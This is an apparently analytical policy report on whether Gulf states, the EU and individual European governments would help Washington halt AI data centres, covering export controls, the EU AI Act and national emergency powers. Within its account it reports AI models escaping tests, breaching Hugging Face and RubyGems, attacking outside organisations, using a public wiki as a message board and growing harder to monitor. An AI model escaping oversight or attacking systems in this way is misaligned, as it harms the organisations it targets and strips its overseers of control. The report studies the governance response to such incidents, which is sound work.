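China can't supply enough chips to fill Stargate UAE. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, no more than the full cluster is meant to hold. Even replacing the roughly 100,000 Nvidia chips in the first two buildings would be difficult. On published specifications, it takes about three of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match one Nvidia Blackwell, so the two buildings would need about 300,000 Ascends. Kessler, the BIS head, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most would stay in China. Huawei's newer chips are better and its output has probably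 grown, but Chinese developers want those chips too.

A developer that switched to Huawei's Ascend chips would risk breaking American export rules, as the Commerce Department warned in May 2025. A developer already defying Washington might accept that risk, but it would still need skilled engineers and time to adapt its software to unfamiliar machines. Microsoft executives told CSIS that switching costs would lock the UAE into American technology. CSIS was sceptical, because Anthropic already runs its models on several kinds of chip and G42 wants to offer computing that hides the type of chip from the customer. But the alternative suppliers G42 had found by then, Cerebras and Qualcomm, are American companies subject to the same export controls.

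CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*, written shortly before the war, calls China a viable alternative for Saudi Arabia and the UAE, noting that it regulates its chip exports less tightly and leads in open models. That assessment is reasonable for ordinary government services, which need far fewer chips. A ministry could run its Arabic chatbot on a modest Huawei cluster in Riyadh, but that wouldn't be enough to keep OpenAI as a tenant.

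Models are much easier to replace than chips. The best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, are some months behind the American ones and run on Nvidia chips. If Washington stopped an American developer's model, the host could run a Chinese one on the same machines, perhaps within days. It would lose some quality, and companies would have to test their applications again, but at least some government services would come back. This fallback makes a halt easier to accept, though it may not last. The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* notes that in July Beijing was weighing limits on foreign access to its leading models.

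Over several years, Chinese suppliers could become a more serious option. Emirati officials told CSIS's researchers that they had been willing to drop Chinese AI technology mainly because American technology was better. Huawei was telling them that slow export approvals proved the Americans unreliable. A US order that shut down an Emirati cluster over a contract dispute would support Huawei's argument. Even if Washington got the shutdown it wanted, American companies might lose some sales over the next decade.

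### The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar compared

The UAE is the most likely of the three to join quickly. It sides with Washington on advanced AI but keeps its Chinese trade and telecoms suppliers. It supported Washington openly in the war and would not want to lose the Country Group A:5 status it gained. It would probably comply within a day or two and say as little as possible. Washington could help by asking privately, because a public demand, especially one that mentioned China, would force Abu Dhabi to choose publicly between the United States and China, its largest trading partner.

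Saudi Arabia tends to hedge by staying out of international groups. It attended meetings of BRICS, the group that includes China and Russia, but put off formal membership to protect its ties with Washington, according to Reuters' *Saudi Arabia sits on fence over BRICS*. It also hasn't joined the San Francisco Declaration, although it isn't clear whether it declined or Washington never asked. The UAE has joined both.

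The Saudis still want a lot from Washington. Verfassungsblog's *US–Saudi Arabia Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) reports that on 22 July the United States announced an agreement to help them build a civilian nuclear programme. Saudi Arabia's Humain also needs a licence for every large chip order, while the UAE's G42 doesn't, and relations between the two monarchies have been getting worse. Riyadh would therefore have an obvious request to make in return for complying, the same chip status as the UAE. Negotiating that might delay compliance by a week, unless the AI system were plainly dangerous. Washington could also use the rivalry to speed compliance, because neither country would want the other to get the credit for acting faster.

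Qatar has the least room to refuse Washington. It is small, and its safety depends on the American air base at Al Udeid and a US promise that a president could withdraw. Its main business with China is natural gas, sold under contracts lasting up to 27 years, and nothing that happened in a Doha data centre would affect those contracts. American companies are also due to operate two-thirds of the chips Qatar has been promised.

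Qatar might still slow compliance by offering to mediate. It has hosted talks between many enemies, and it owns shares in Anthropic and xAI. A meeting in Doha between the developer and the White House might be useful in a contract dispute, but it would waste days in an emergency.

### If Beijing had no objection

A host can cite its ties with China as a reason not to comply only if China objects to what Washington is asking for. Beijing does dislike Pax Silica. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, calls the signatories an exclusive "small circle" and accuses them of blockading the AI supply chain. But it objects to China being shut out. An order to halt OpenAI in Abu Dhabi would shut out an American company, and Chinese developers would gain customers.

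Beijing might worry about the precedent, since Washington could next ask the Emiratis to close Alibaba's data centres. It might also be pleased to see Washington cripple a leading American company over a contract. Neither reaction would give Abu Dhabi much reason to refuse. A Gulf host would have more reason to refuse if Washington suspected that Chinese agents had stolen a model through a Gulf data centre. Beijing would deny the theft, and a host that cooperated with the investigation would seem to be endorsing the accusation.

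An AI system that had escaped its operator's control would also threaten China, so Washington and Beijing might ask for the same thing. Trump and Xi touched on the subject when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, days after the signing in San Francisco. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and that, according to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

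The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement. Two years earlier, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House included that agreement in its published summary of the meeting.

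The most practical step came after an earlier summit in September, when Washington announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). None of this commits either country to stopping a developer or asking a third country to do so. Still, American officials could quote the phrase about human control to a hesitant Gulf government, which could then ask Beijing whether it meant it.

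Beijing could speed compliance without formally joining the request. If it didn't object, a host could no longer claim to be caught between two patrons. If China also wanted the machines shut down, the host would lose bargaining power because it couldn't hint at turning to China instead. This would affect Saudi Arabia most, since it has kept the most options open. The host could still ask for evidence and compensation, since those requests don't depend on China.

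Beijing might take longer to agree than Abu Dhabi. Chinese officials would want proof, which might reveal what an American model could do and how its safeguards had failed. Washington, which shared little evidence even with Anthropic in June, would have to decide within hours how much to tell its main rival.

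## Would the European Union follow Washington or act under its own law?

The European Union (EU) probably wouldn't obstruct a US-led action, but it would want its own evidence before using its own powers, and that could take weeks. Those powers come from the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and apply to developers that offer models in Europe, not to data centres. Washington would still need an EU country's government to cooperate to halt a data centre there.

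### Powers over a dangerous model

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models are advanced enough to pose a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. These developers must assess and reduce such risks. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) counts loss of control among them, along with cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents. The Commission, the EU's executive, has sole authority to enforce these duties and delegates the work to its AI Office, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*.

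The Commission's mildest power is to demand documents and other information. Under *Article 91* of the EU's AI Act, each request must set a deadline and warn the developer of fines for incorrect or misleading answers.

The AI Office can evaluate the model if the answers aren't enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires it to consult the AI Board, where the member states sit, first. The Commission can then appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code. A panel of 60 scientists supports the office and can prompt an evaluation by sending it a formal alert.

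The European Commission's strongest power is in Article 93 of the EU AI Act. The Commission can ask a developer to meet its basic duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is formally a request, but a developer that refuses can face a fine. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

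The law sets looser conditions for withdrawing a model than for fixing it. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but it can ask for a withdrawal whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". The dialogue is optional in both cases. On paper, the Commission could therefore ask a developer to pull a model from the European market without evaluating it. The developer would surely object that a ban shouldn't be easier to impose than a fix, and EU courts generally expect regulators to choose the mildest measure that works.

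Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would exceed €9 billion, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The Commission can also fine a developer for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

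Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, did not change that date. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. It also expanded the AI Office's role to include supervising chatbots and other systems from the same company as the underlying model.

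A separate regulation on procedure took effect on 10 August. Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and let it reply in writing. But the regulation's preamble, published on EUR-Lex, allows the Commission to request measures before it opens proceedings, so it could request a withdrawal without first taking those steps.

The draft regulation went further. It provided for interim measures in urgent cases, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*. The summary of the final version in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* doesn't mention them. The draft also let the Commission demand access to model weights and to the infrastructure that hosts a model, according to the law firm CMS. Such access would help experts inspect a running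 cluster but wouldn't let them shut it down.

### The AI Office's first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, described them in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The requests included questions about how developers stop people or an AI from stealing a model, outside testers' access, and how developers monitor a model after release. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

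The AI Office then turned to a series of incidents in which models escaped from testing. Over the summer, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic reported that one of its models had attacked three outside organisations during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the case as the first test of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing.

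In November the Commission asked both companies for further details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

By 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It has not announced any evaluation, restriction or fine under its new powers.

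The Commission moved slowly compared with Washington, which issued its June order three days after Anthropic released Fable 5. But the Commission was investigating escapes that had apparently ended, and it might move faster against a system that was still loose.

The AI Office also relies on developers to report incidents. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, OpenAI failed to file a required report on a May incident in which its models escaped a test and reached RubyGems, a library of software packages.

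A Commission official says in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) that the office has 145 staff, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. Christoph notes that few outside experts are qualified to evaluate the most advanced models either. The EU does have some knowledge of its own, because its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has been testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

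### Gaps in the Act

The AI Act is essentially a product law, built around the moment a company puts something on the market, and it also exempts research. A developer that used a European cluster to test an unreleased model could therefore argue that the Act didn't apply.

The Commission disagrees, and told Soares that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. On this view, an escape during a test could be a breach because the developer had failed to assess the risk properly. But Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts haven't agreed on what the AI Office can do about a model before its release.

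Even if the Commission is right, it couldn't use its quickest remedy, withdrawing the model, because the model isn't on the market. It would have to ask the developer to reduce the risk, which the Act allows only after an evaluation. The developer could, for example, cut the system off from the internet, an idea that Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin raised with Soares.

The Act does not cover governments' own security work. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

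| What the European machines are doing | What the Commission could do under the Act |
|---|---|
| Serving a released model to customers in the EU | Ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it |
| Serving a released model only to customers elsewhere | Investigate if the developer also offers the model in the EU, though withdrawing it there might leave these machines running |
| Training or testing an unreleased model | Perhaps ask for safety measures after an evaluation, if the Act applies at all |
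| Running a model only for a country's armed forces or intelligence services | Nothing |

The EU's response would also depend on Washington's reason for acting. Loss of control clearly falls within the AI Office's remit. So, to a lesser extent, does the theft of a model, since developers must keep their models secure, though the obvious remedy for theft is better security, not withdrawal. But if Washington were acting only because of a contract dispute with a developer, like the Pentagon's with Anthropic, the Commission would have no systemic risk to cite and could not lawfully request a withdrawal as a favour.

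### A call on a Friday night

Suppose a European company runs a computing cluster in an EU country for an American developer that is ignoring Washington's order to stop a model. At nine on a Friday evening in Brussels, an American official asks that the site stop serving the developer by midnight.

The official would probably call the national government first, because it controls the police and may be able to give orders to the grid company. In Brussels, the official would call Virkkunen or the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, with the AI Office advising them. Either could promise support that night but could not order the site to stop. The member states could put the developer under EU sanctions, which would bar European companies from dealing with it, but all 27 governments would have to agree, which would be very hard in a weekend.

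The Commission could put pressure on the developer. On Friday night the AI Office could call the company's safety staff, whom it already deals with, and ask what the system was doing. On Saturday it could send a formal request for information with a deadline of a few hours, since Article 91 sets no minimum response time. By Sunday, if the evidence was strong and the model was on sale in Europe, the Commission could ask the developer to withdraw it.

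That would be extraordinarily fast for the Commission, and it might achieve little. A European fine that might arrive a year later would probably not deter a developer already defying its own government. The developer might comply if it hoped to keep its European customers, but the machines could go on serving customers elsewhere.

The Commission would probably be more useful to the national government. If its experts had seen Washington's evidence and found it convincing, a prime minister could cite them in parliament and in court. The Commission could promise not to challenge the shutdown as a breach of the EU's single-market rules. It could also ask other member states to turn the developer away if it tried to relocate there. It could do this without a formal decision under the AI Act.

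### Could Brussels move first?

The Commission has a better legal basis than Washington for acting against a dangerous model. It could act without a request from Washington, and it wouldn't have to stretch its law the way the Commerce Department arguably stretched export controls in June. Developers must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", so the office could learn about a dangerous system while American officials were still deciding what to do.

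The harm might also reach Europe first. According to Cornelißen, OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Six days later Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control, and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" them.

Others in Brussels want it to use those powers. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office could already restrict or recall dangerous models. He urged the Commission to give the office the staff and political backing to act immediately. Christoph recalls that the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of gaining its powers under the Digital Services Act, a similar law covering large online platforms.

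The AI Office's record so far suggests otherwise. The duty to report didn't work for RubyGems, and Regnier's warning led to more questions but no restrictions. When Amodei called in September for a slowdown in AI development, a Commission spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The law may be in place, but the Commission had not yet used most of it.

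American pressure is another reason for the Commission not to go first. In July, the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large technology companies. Soares reports that Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". If the Commission withdrew OpenAI's best model on its own initiative, it could expect a similar or worse reaction.

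A request from Washington would remove that fear, because Trump could hardly punish the EU for doing what his own officials had asked. The Commission is unlikely to move first, but after such a request it might act faster than its record suggests.

### Waiting for a European finding

The European Commission calls the AI Office's informal talks with developers a "first tool of choice" and keeps formal powers for cases where the talks aren't sufficient.

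The Commission would also have good legal reasons to wait. A developer could challenge a withdrawal in the EU's courts, where the Commission would have to show why it believed the model was dangerous and couldn't rely on an informal assurance from Washington. American agencies might hesitate to hand over secret evidence, since a developer facing a fine can ask to see the Commission's file. The Commission would also have to show that the risk existed "at Union level", and evidence that a system was attacking American networks might not be enough.

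Even a hurried evaluation would probably take at least a week or two, and longer if the developer resisted, because the AI Office would have to consult the member states, find experts, get access to the model and test it. A fine would come much later. The Commission's early cases under the Digital Services Act led to no fines in the first year, even though the team handling them was larger and had experience from competition law.

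This is the most likely course in an ordinary dispute or a suspected leak, because it matches what the Commission has done since August. It is less likely in an emergency. The Act lets the Commission ask for a withdrawal without a dialogue or an evaluation, and officials who believed a system was spreading would be unlikely to insist on both.

Waiting for a European finding would often do little harm, since Washington doesn't need one to give orders to an American developer or cloud company. It would do harm if the operator was European and the national government refused to act until Brussels had decided. A government that wanted to delay could reasonably point out that the EU has an office for judging such risks and that it hadn't finished its assessment.

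### Resisting a threat

European officials might resist if Washington backed its request with a threat. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* calls Washington "increasingly a selective gatekeeper" and defines AI coercion as using or withholding AI systems, networks or hardware to influence another country. By that definition, warning a country that it would get no more chips unless it halted a site would be coercion, even if the danger was real. If the EU gave in, Washington might use the same threat to fight the next fine on Google. European officials would find such a threat credible because Washington cut off both allies and enemies in June.

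The EU has started trying to reduce its dependence. The Technological Sovereignty Package, which the Commission proposed on 3 June, includes new laws on chips and on cloud computing and AI. It is meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The Commission wants about €422 billion of investment over a decade but hasn't settled who will pay, according to Nolan.

The package is weak evidence that the EU would refuse a request. Only about 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong requirement for European sovereignty, and suppliers from anywhere could compete for the rest. Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under pressure from Washington. If she is right, the package suggests that the EU gives way to American pressure at least sometimes.

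If the package works, European companies will eventually run more of the continent's computing. Washington can't give those companies orders, so it would have to ask for help at more sites.

The EU also has a law for this situation, the anti-coercion instrument, in force since December 2023. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens measures affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state change a decision. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case. The Council of the EU, where national ministers meet, then has about eight weeks to decide by qualified majority whether there was coercion. The EU must also try to negotiate before it retaliates with measures such as tariffs or bans on foreign companies bidding for public contracts.

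Under this law, a threat to impose tariffs or withhold chips unless a government halted a data centre would probably count as coercion, although Washington would answer that its chip controls are about security. A simple request to halt the site wouldn't count, and neither would an American order to an American company. The EU might need six months after a threat to find formally that it was coercion.

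The instrument is therefore useful mainly as a deterrent. The EU has been reluctant to use it and did not do so in the law's first two years. In January 2026 Emmanuel Macron wanted the EU to invoke it after Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland, but Trump dropped the threat within days. It is hard to tell how much the instrument influenced his decision.

The Commission's treatment of American companies is better evidence that it can stand up to pressure. It announced the fine on Google despite months of complaints from Washington. After Trump's threat, it kept questioning OpenAI and Anthropic and began preparing formal cases against them. But the Commission was defending its own decisions about its own market. That doesn't show that it would refuse to help stop a dangerous system, especially as Brussels wants Washington's agreement on global AI rules. Uuk cites a Financial Times report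 that Brussels renewed its push for a pact in November, after Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections.

The European Union is most likely to resist if Washington is acting over a contract dispute with a developer. If the developer's system were dangerous, American officials could show the Commission evidence and would have little need for threats. In a contract dispute they would have no such evidence and might rely mainly on threats, and the AI Act would give the Commission no lawful way to help even if it wanted to.

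## Which European governments would join soonest, and which would hold back?

To halt a data centre in Europe, Washington would have to persuade a national government, because the European Commission can't order a site to stop. Norway and Britain would probably act soonest, and France would probably hold back longest. Ireland would let American companies obey American orders but would probably wait for Brussels before using its own powers. This ranking could change in a clear emergency, when France might act as fast as any other government.

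### Where the machines are

Most of Europe's AI computing is in the Nordic countries today. Europe 2031 forecasts that France will have 37% of Europe's AI computing by 2031, and Norway and Germany 9% each. That would be about 7.7 gigawatts in France and 1.9 in Norway, out of almost 21 gigawatts forecast for Europe. Even France would have only about 2% of the world's AI computing.

The forecast places the largest AI clusters outside Ireland, so Germany and Portugal will probably be bigger AI hosts. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google run large cloud data centres around Dublin, and OpenAI and Anthropic serve European customers through Irish subsidiaries. Data centres used about 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024. MUFG (2026), a Japanese bank, counts only 55 data centres in Ireland, compared with 523 in Britain, but it includes those of every size and use.

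| | Britain | Norway | France | Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier compute | Little; the largest planned site has lost Microsoft | Growing, mostly for American companies | Modest now, probably Europe's most by 2031 | American cloud data centres, few known AI clusters |
| Developer of its own | Google DeepMind, owned by Alphabet | None at the frontier | Mistral | None |
| Intelligence ties to Washington | Closest | Close, especially on Russia | Looser | Limited; outside NATO |
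| Able to test a model | Yes, if the developer cooperates | No known team | Small institute | No known team |
| Who would decide | Prime minister | Cabinet | President | Cabinet, probably after asking Brussels |

The differences matter mainly at sites that a local or European company runs, since elsewhere these governments would only have to stand aside.

### Britain has testers but no law to stop a model

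Britain could check an American claim about a dangerous system faster than any other European country. Its AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 models, according to Hansard, and calls itself the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research. The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting between then prime minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

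In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published work on whether AI models would sabotage safety research. The institute has also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. A host government would ask similar questions about a system that had reportedly escaped control, so British officials could start from tests they had already run.

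The institute can also reach the prime minister quickly. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also an AI adviser to Keir Starmer. On 29 November the institute wrote to his successor, Andy Burnham, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though this remained "highly uncertain". Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He was already due to appear before them, so this is weak evidence of how fast he would act in a crisis.

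Burnham told the MPs that humans had to remain in control of AI. Britain will chair the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles for it:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
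- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. He would now find it embarrassing to refuse a request to stop a system that had escaped control. But the compact is only a proposal, and its principles don't settle who would switch off a machine in another country or how much evidence they would need. Burnham hopes for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, though he accepts that governments may have to start work on safeguards sooner, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

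Britain has no law designed for action against an AI developer. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's AI safety rules, including the lack of powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment and the institute's reliance on voluntary access from developers. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) called for a new law and a single AI regulator. Burnham wants international principles first and has set no date for a bill. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

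In an emergency, ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 to make temporary regulations against a threat of serious damage. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and ministers didn't use this power even during the Covid pandemic. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament hasn't yet passed, would bring data centres under cyber-security rules. As introduced in 2025, it would also let ministers give regulated companies orders on national security grounds. Neither measure would be much use in a contract dispute between Washington and a developer.

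A developer could also keep its model from the testers. Westminster Brief reports that the government has told Parliament the institute engaged with all the frontier companies before they released their models. But AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report from this autumn that Anthropic had withheld its latest model. A developer defying Washington would probably cooperate even less. The institute might then have to rely on American evidence, or on whatever it could learn from machines in Britain.

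There may not be many such machines. Microsoft was to fund a supercomputer with more than 23,000 Nvidia chips in Loughton, Essex, on a site that Nscale hopes to make Britain's largest AI data centre. *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Microsoft has withdrawn and that the site won't get its grid connection until the 2030s.

Britain might therefore contribute more by vouching for Washington's evidence and by pressing Nscale, which also runs sites abroad, to cooperate. Nscale would probably comply, because a fight with Washington could ruin it. The company has agreements with Microsoft worth $44 billion through 2033 and plans to list its shares in New York.

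The best argument against a quick British answer is Burnham's own diplomacy. He has presented Britain as an "honest broker" on AI, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). If he closed a site on Washington's word, China and other G20 members might trust him less. He could reduce that risk by publishing the institute's findings, but he would have to wait for them.

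### Norway can act without Brussels

Norway has no leading developer to protect, and its largest AI sites serve foreign companies. In 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate Norway, near Narvik, as its first European data centre. According to TechRadar, the site was to have 100,000 Nvidia chips and OpenAI as its first customer. TechRepublic's *Stargate Norway* reported that Norwegian start-ups and researchers would get priority, and that spare capacity would be available to users in Britain and elsewhere in northern Europe. Microsoft now seems to be the main user at Narvik. A halt ordered by Oslo might disrupt foreign customers more than Norwegians.

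Norway is outside the EU but belongs to its single market through the European Economic Area (EEA) agreement. It adopts most single-market laws without a vote on them. Each law must be added to the agreement and then to Norwegian law, and the EFTA Surveillance Authority, rather than the Commission, usually enforces it. The AI Act therefore applies in Norway later and less directly than in France.

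Norway keeps its own foreign and security policy, so its prime minister wouldn't need the other European governments to agree before halting a site, and couldn't easily claim to be waiting for the AI Office.

Norway would also get less help if it refused. The EU's anti-coercion instrument protects the Union and its member states, so the EU couldn't use it for Norway. In January 2026 Trump threatened Norway and seven other European countries with tariffs over Greenland. If Norway faced another threat like that, it would have to negotiate alone or hope its neighbours chose to help.

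Norway also has a law it could use. Its Security Act lets the cabinet stop an activity that poses more than a negligible risk to national security, even if it is otherwise legal. In March 2021 the cabinet used the act to block Rolls-Royce's sale of Bergen Engines, which supplied the Norwegian navy, to a Russian-controlled company. The decision came about seven weeks after Rolls-Royce announced the sale. If ministers thought a cluster was dangerous, they could presumably stop it more quickly, because they wouldn't have a buyer and a contract to investigate.

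The act counts relations with other countries among Norway's national security interests. Ministers could therefore argue that the act covers an urgent American request even if the danger to Norway was unclear. A court might not accept that argument if Washington only had a dispute with a developer.

Norwegian and American intelligence officers work closely together, especially on Russia's Northern Fleet, which is based just across Norway's border. That would give Washington a trusted channel for sharing secret evidence. But knowing how to track submarines doesn't help in judging whether an AI model has escaped control, and Norway has no known team that could test one.

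This lack of testers is the best reason to doubt that Norway would answer quickly. The cabinet would have to take Washington's word, only months after the American order of June gave Europe little explanation. It could ask the British institute for a second opinion, and might get one the same day if the institute had already examined the system. Otherwise, both governments would have to wait for an examination.

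### France has Mistral, and a campus shared with Abu Dhabi

Of the four, only France has an independent developer, Mistral, that it hopes will compete with American ones. Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023, and the French state has promoted it since. Later in 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, partly because the French government feared the rules would hold Mistral back.

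If Washington wanted Mistral stopped, France would almost certainly refuse without strong evidence of its own. Action against OpenAI or Anthropic is more likely, and joining it would serve Mistral's interests, because some of the American company's customers would need another supplier. France might be more concerned about the precedent, because its government could hardly tell voters that the country's computing is sovereign if it let Washington decide when a data centre near Paris must close.

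That could become a practical question at the campus Mistral is planning with Abu Dhabi's MGX at Fouju, south-east of Paris. They announced it in May 2025 with Nvidia and the state bank Bpifrance, with a target of 1.4 gigawatts and the first machines running in 2028. The plan has apparently grown to as much as 3 gigawatts, which would be almost two-fifths of the computing capacity forecast for France in 2031.

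Suppose an American developer rents part of the finished campus and defies an order from Washington. France would have legal authority over the site, but Washington could also ask Abu Dhabi to intervene. MGX helps to pay for the campus, and G42, one of MGX's founders, needs American approval to keep buying chips for use in the UAE. The Emiratis would therefore have good reason to press the campus company to drop the tenant, even if Paris hadn't decided what to do. Washington could also tell Nvidia to stop supplying the campus.

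The Emirati money therefore makes the site easier for Washington to reach. How much easier depends on MGX's voting rights, and Bpifrance could oppose MGX from inside the company. The French government could also order the site to keep running. Abu Dhabi would then have offended Paris without stopping the machines, so it might prefer to ask Macron quietly first.

If the target were Mistral itself, the same investors would be a weakness for France, because its national champion would depend on an American chip supplier and on an investor whose government wants to stay on good terms with Washington. France could protect Mistral's buildings, but it could not guarantee the company's next delivery of chips.

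France has some means of checking American evidence. Its foreign intelligence service is large, and France cooperates with the United States through NATO and against terrorism. But it isn't one of the Five Eyes, the group in which the United States shares intelligence most freely with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. France founded a national institute for AI evaluation and security in January 2025, but the institute mostly coordinates existing agencies and has far less experience than Britain in testing American models. French experts would probably need longer to reach a view, and ministers would be less inclined to accept an American one in the meantime.

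France could still act quickly if it believed the danger was real. In May 2024, during riots in the French territory of New Caledonia, the government blocked TikTok there on the day it declared a state of emergency. Almost a year later, France's highest administrative court ruled that the block had been unlawful. The president can call ministers, generals and intelligence chiefs to a defence council at short notice, and the national grid company is publicly owned. The government could therefore probably cut power to a dangerous site within hours and deal with legal challenges afterwards.

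### Ireland would rather not act alone

American cloud companies own most of Ireland's computing capacity, which makes Washington's easiest request even easier to carry out there. Amazon or Microsoft would receive the order in the United States and carry it out in Dublin. The Irish government would have little reason to interfere, since ten companies, most of them American, pay more than half of its corporation tax.

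However, if OpenAI or Anthropic cut off European customers on Washington's orders, a customer could ask an Irish court to hold the company's Irish subsidiary to its contract. The government couldn't tell the judge what to decide, so the courts might delay the action even while ministers were trying to help.

Ireland would be harder to persuade to halt a site on its own authority. It is militarily neutral and outside NATO, so Washington has fewer established ways of showing it secret evidence. It has no known team for testing a leading model. A minister who sent inspectors into an American company's data centre would also worry about driving away other American companies. The government would probably ask the EU's AI Office for its view and other EU countries to act with it, particularly while Ireland holds the rotating presidency of the EU's Council, which ends on 31 December.

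Yet an Irish regulator has acted quickly and alone against an American AI developer. In August 2024 the Data Protection Commission went to the High Court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train Grok, xAI's AI model. X agreed within days to suspend the practice. The commission had a clear duty under EU privacy law and a court that could hear the case urgently. No Irish body has an equally clear duty to switch off a dangerous AI system, and giving one that duty would probably speed up Ireland's response more than any pressure from Washington.

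### Which features predict speed

A host government that can see and understand the evidence will probably respond soonest in an emergency or after a leak. Britain is well placed because it belongs to the Five Eyes and has its own AI institute. But sharing intelligence with Washington doesn't guarantee agreement. In August 2013 David Cameron's government published its intelligence assessment of a chemical attack in Syria and asked the House of Commons to back military action in principle. MPs voted against it by 285 to 272. France, which is outside the Five Eyes, was ready to join American strikes.

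A testing institute can also slow a government down, because ministers will want to hear from it before they act and its scientists may want another week for tests. A government without one, such as Norway's, could conceivably join before Britain on weaker evidence. An institute probably saves time overall when it has already tested the model and can compare the American claim with its own results, but it could delay a decision if the developer had kept the model to itself.

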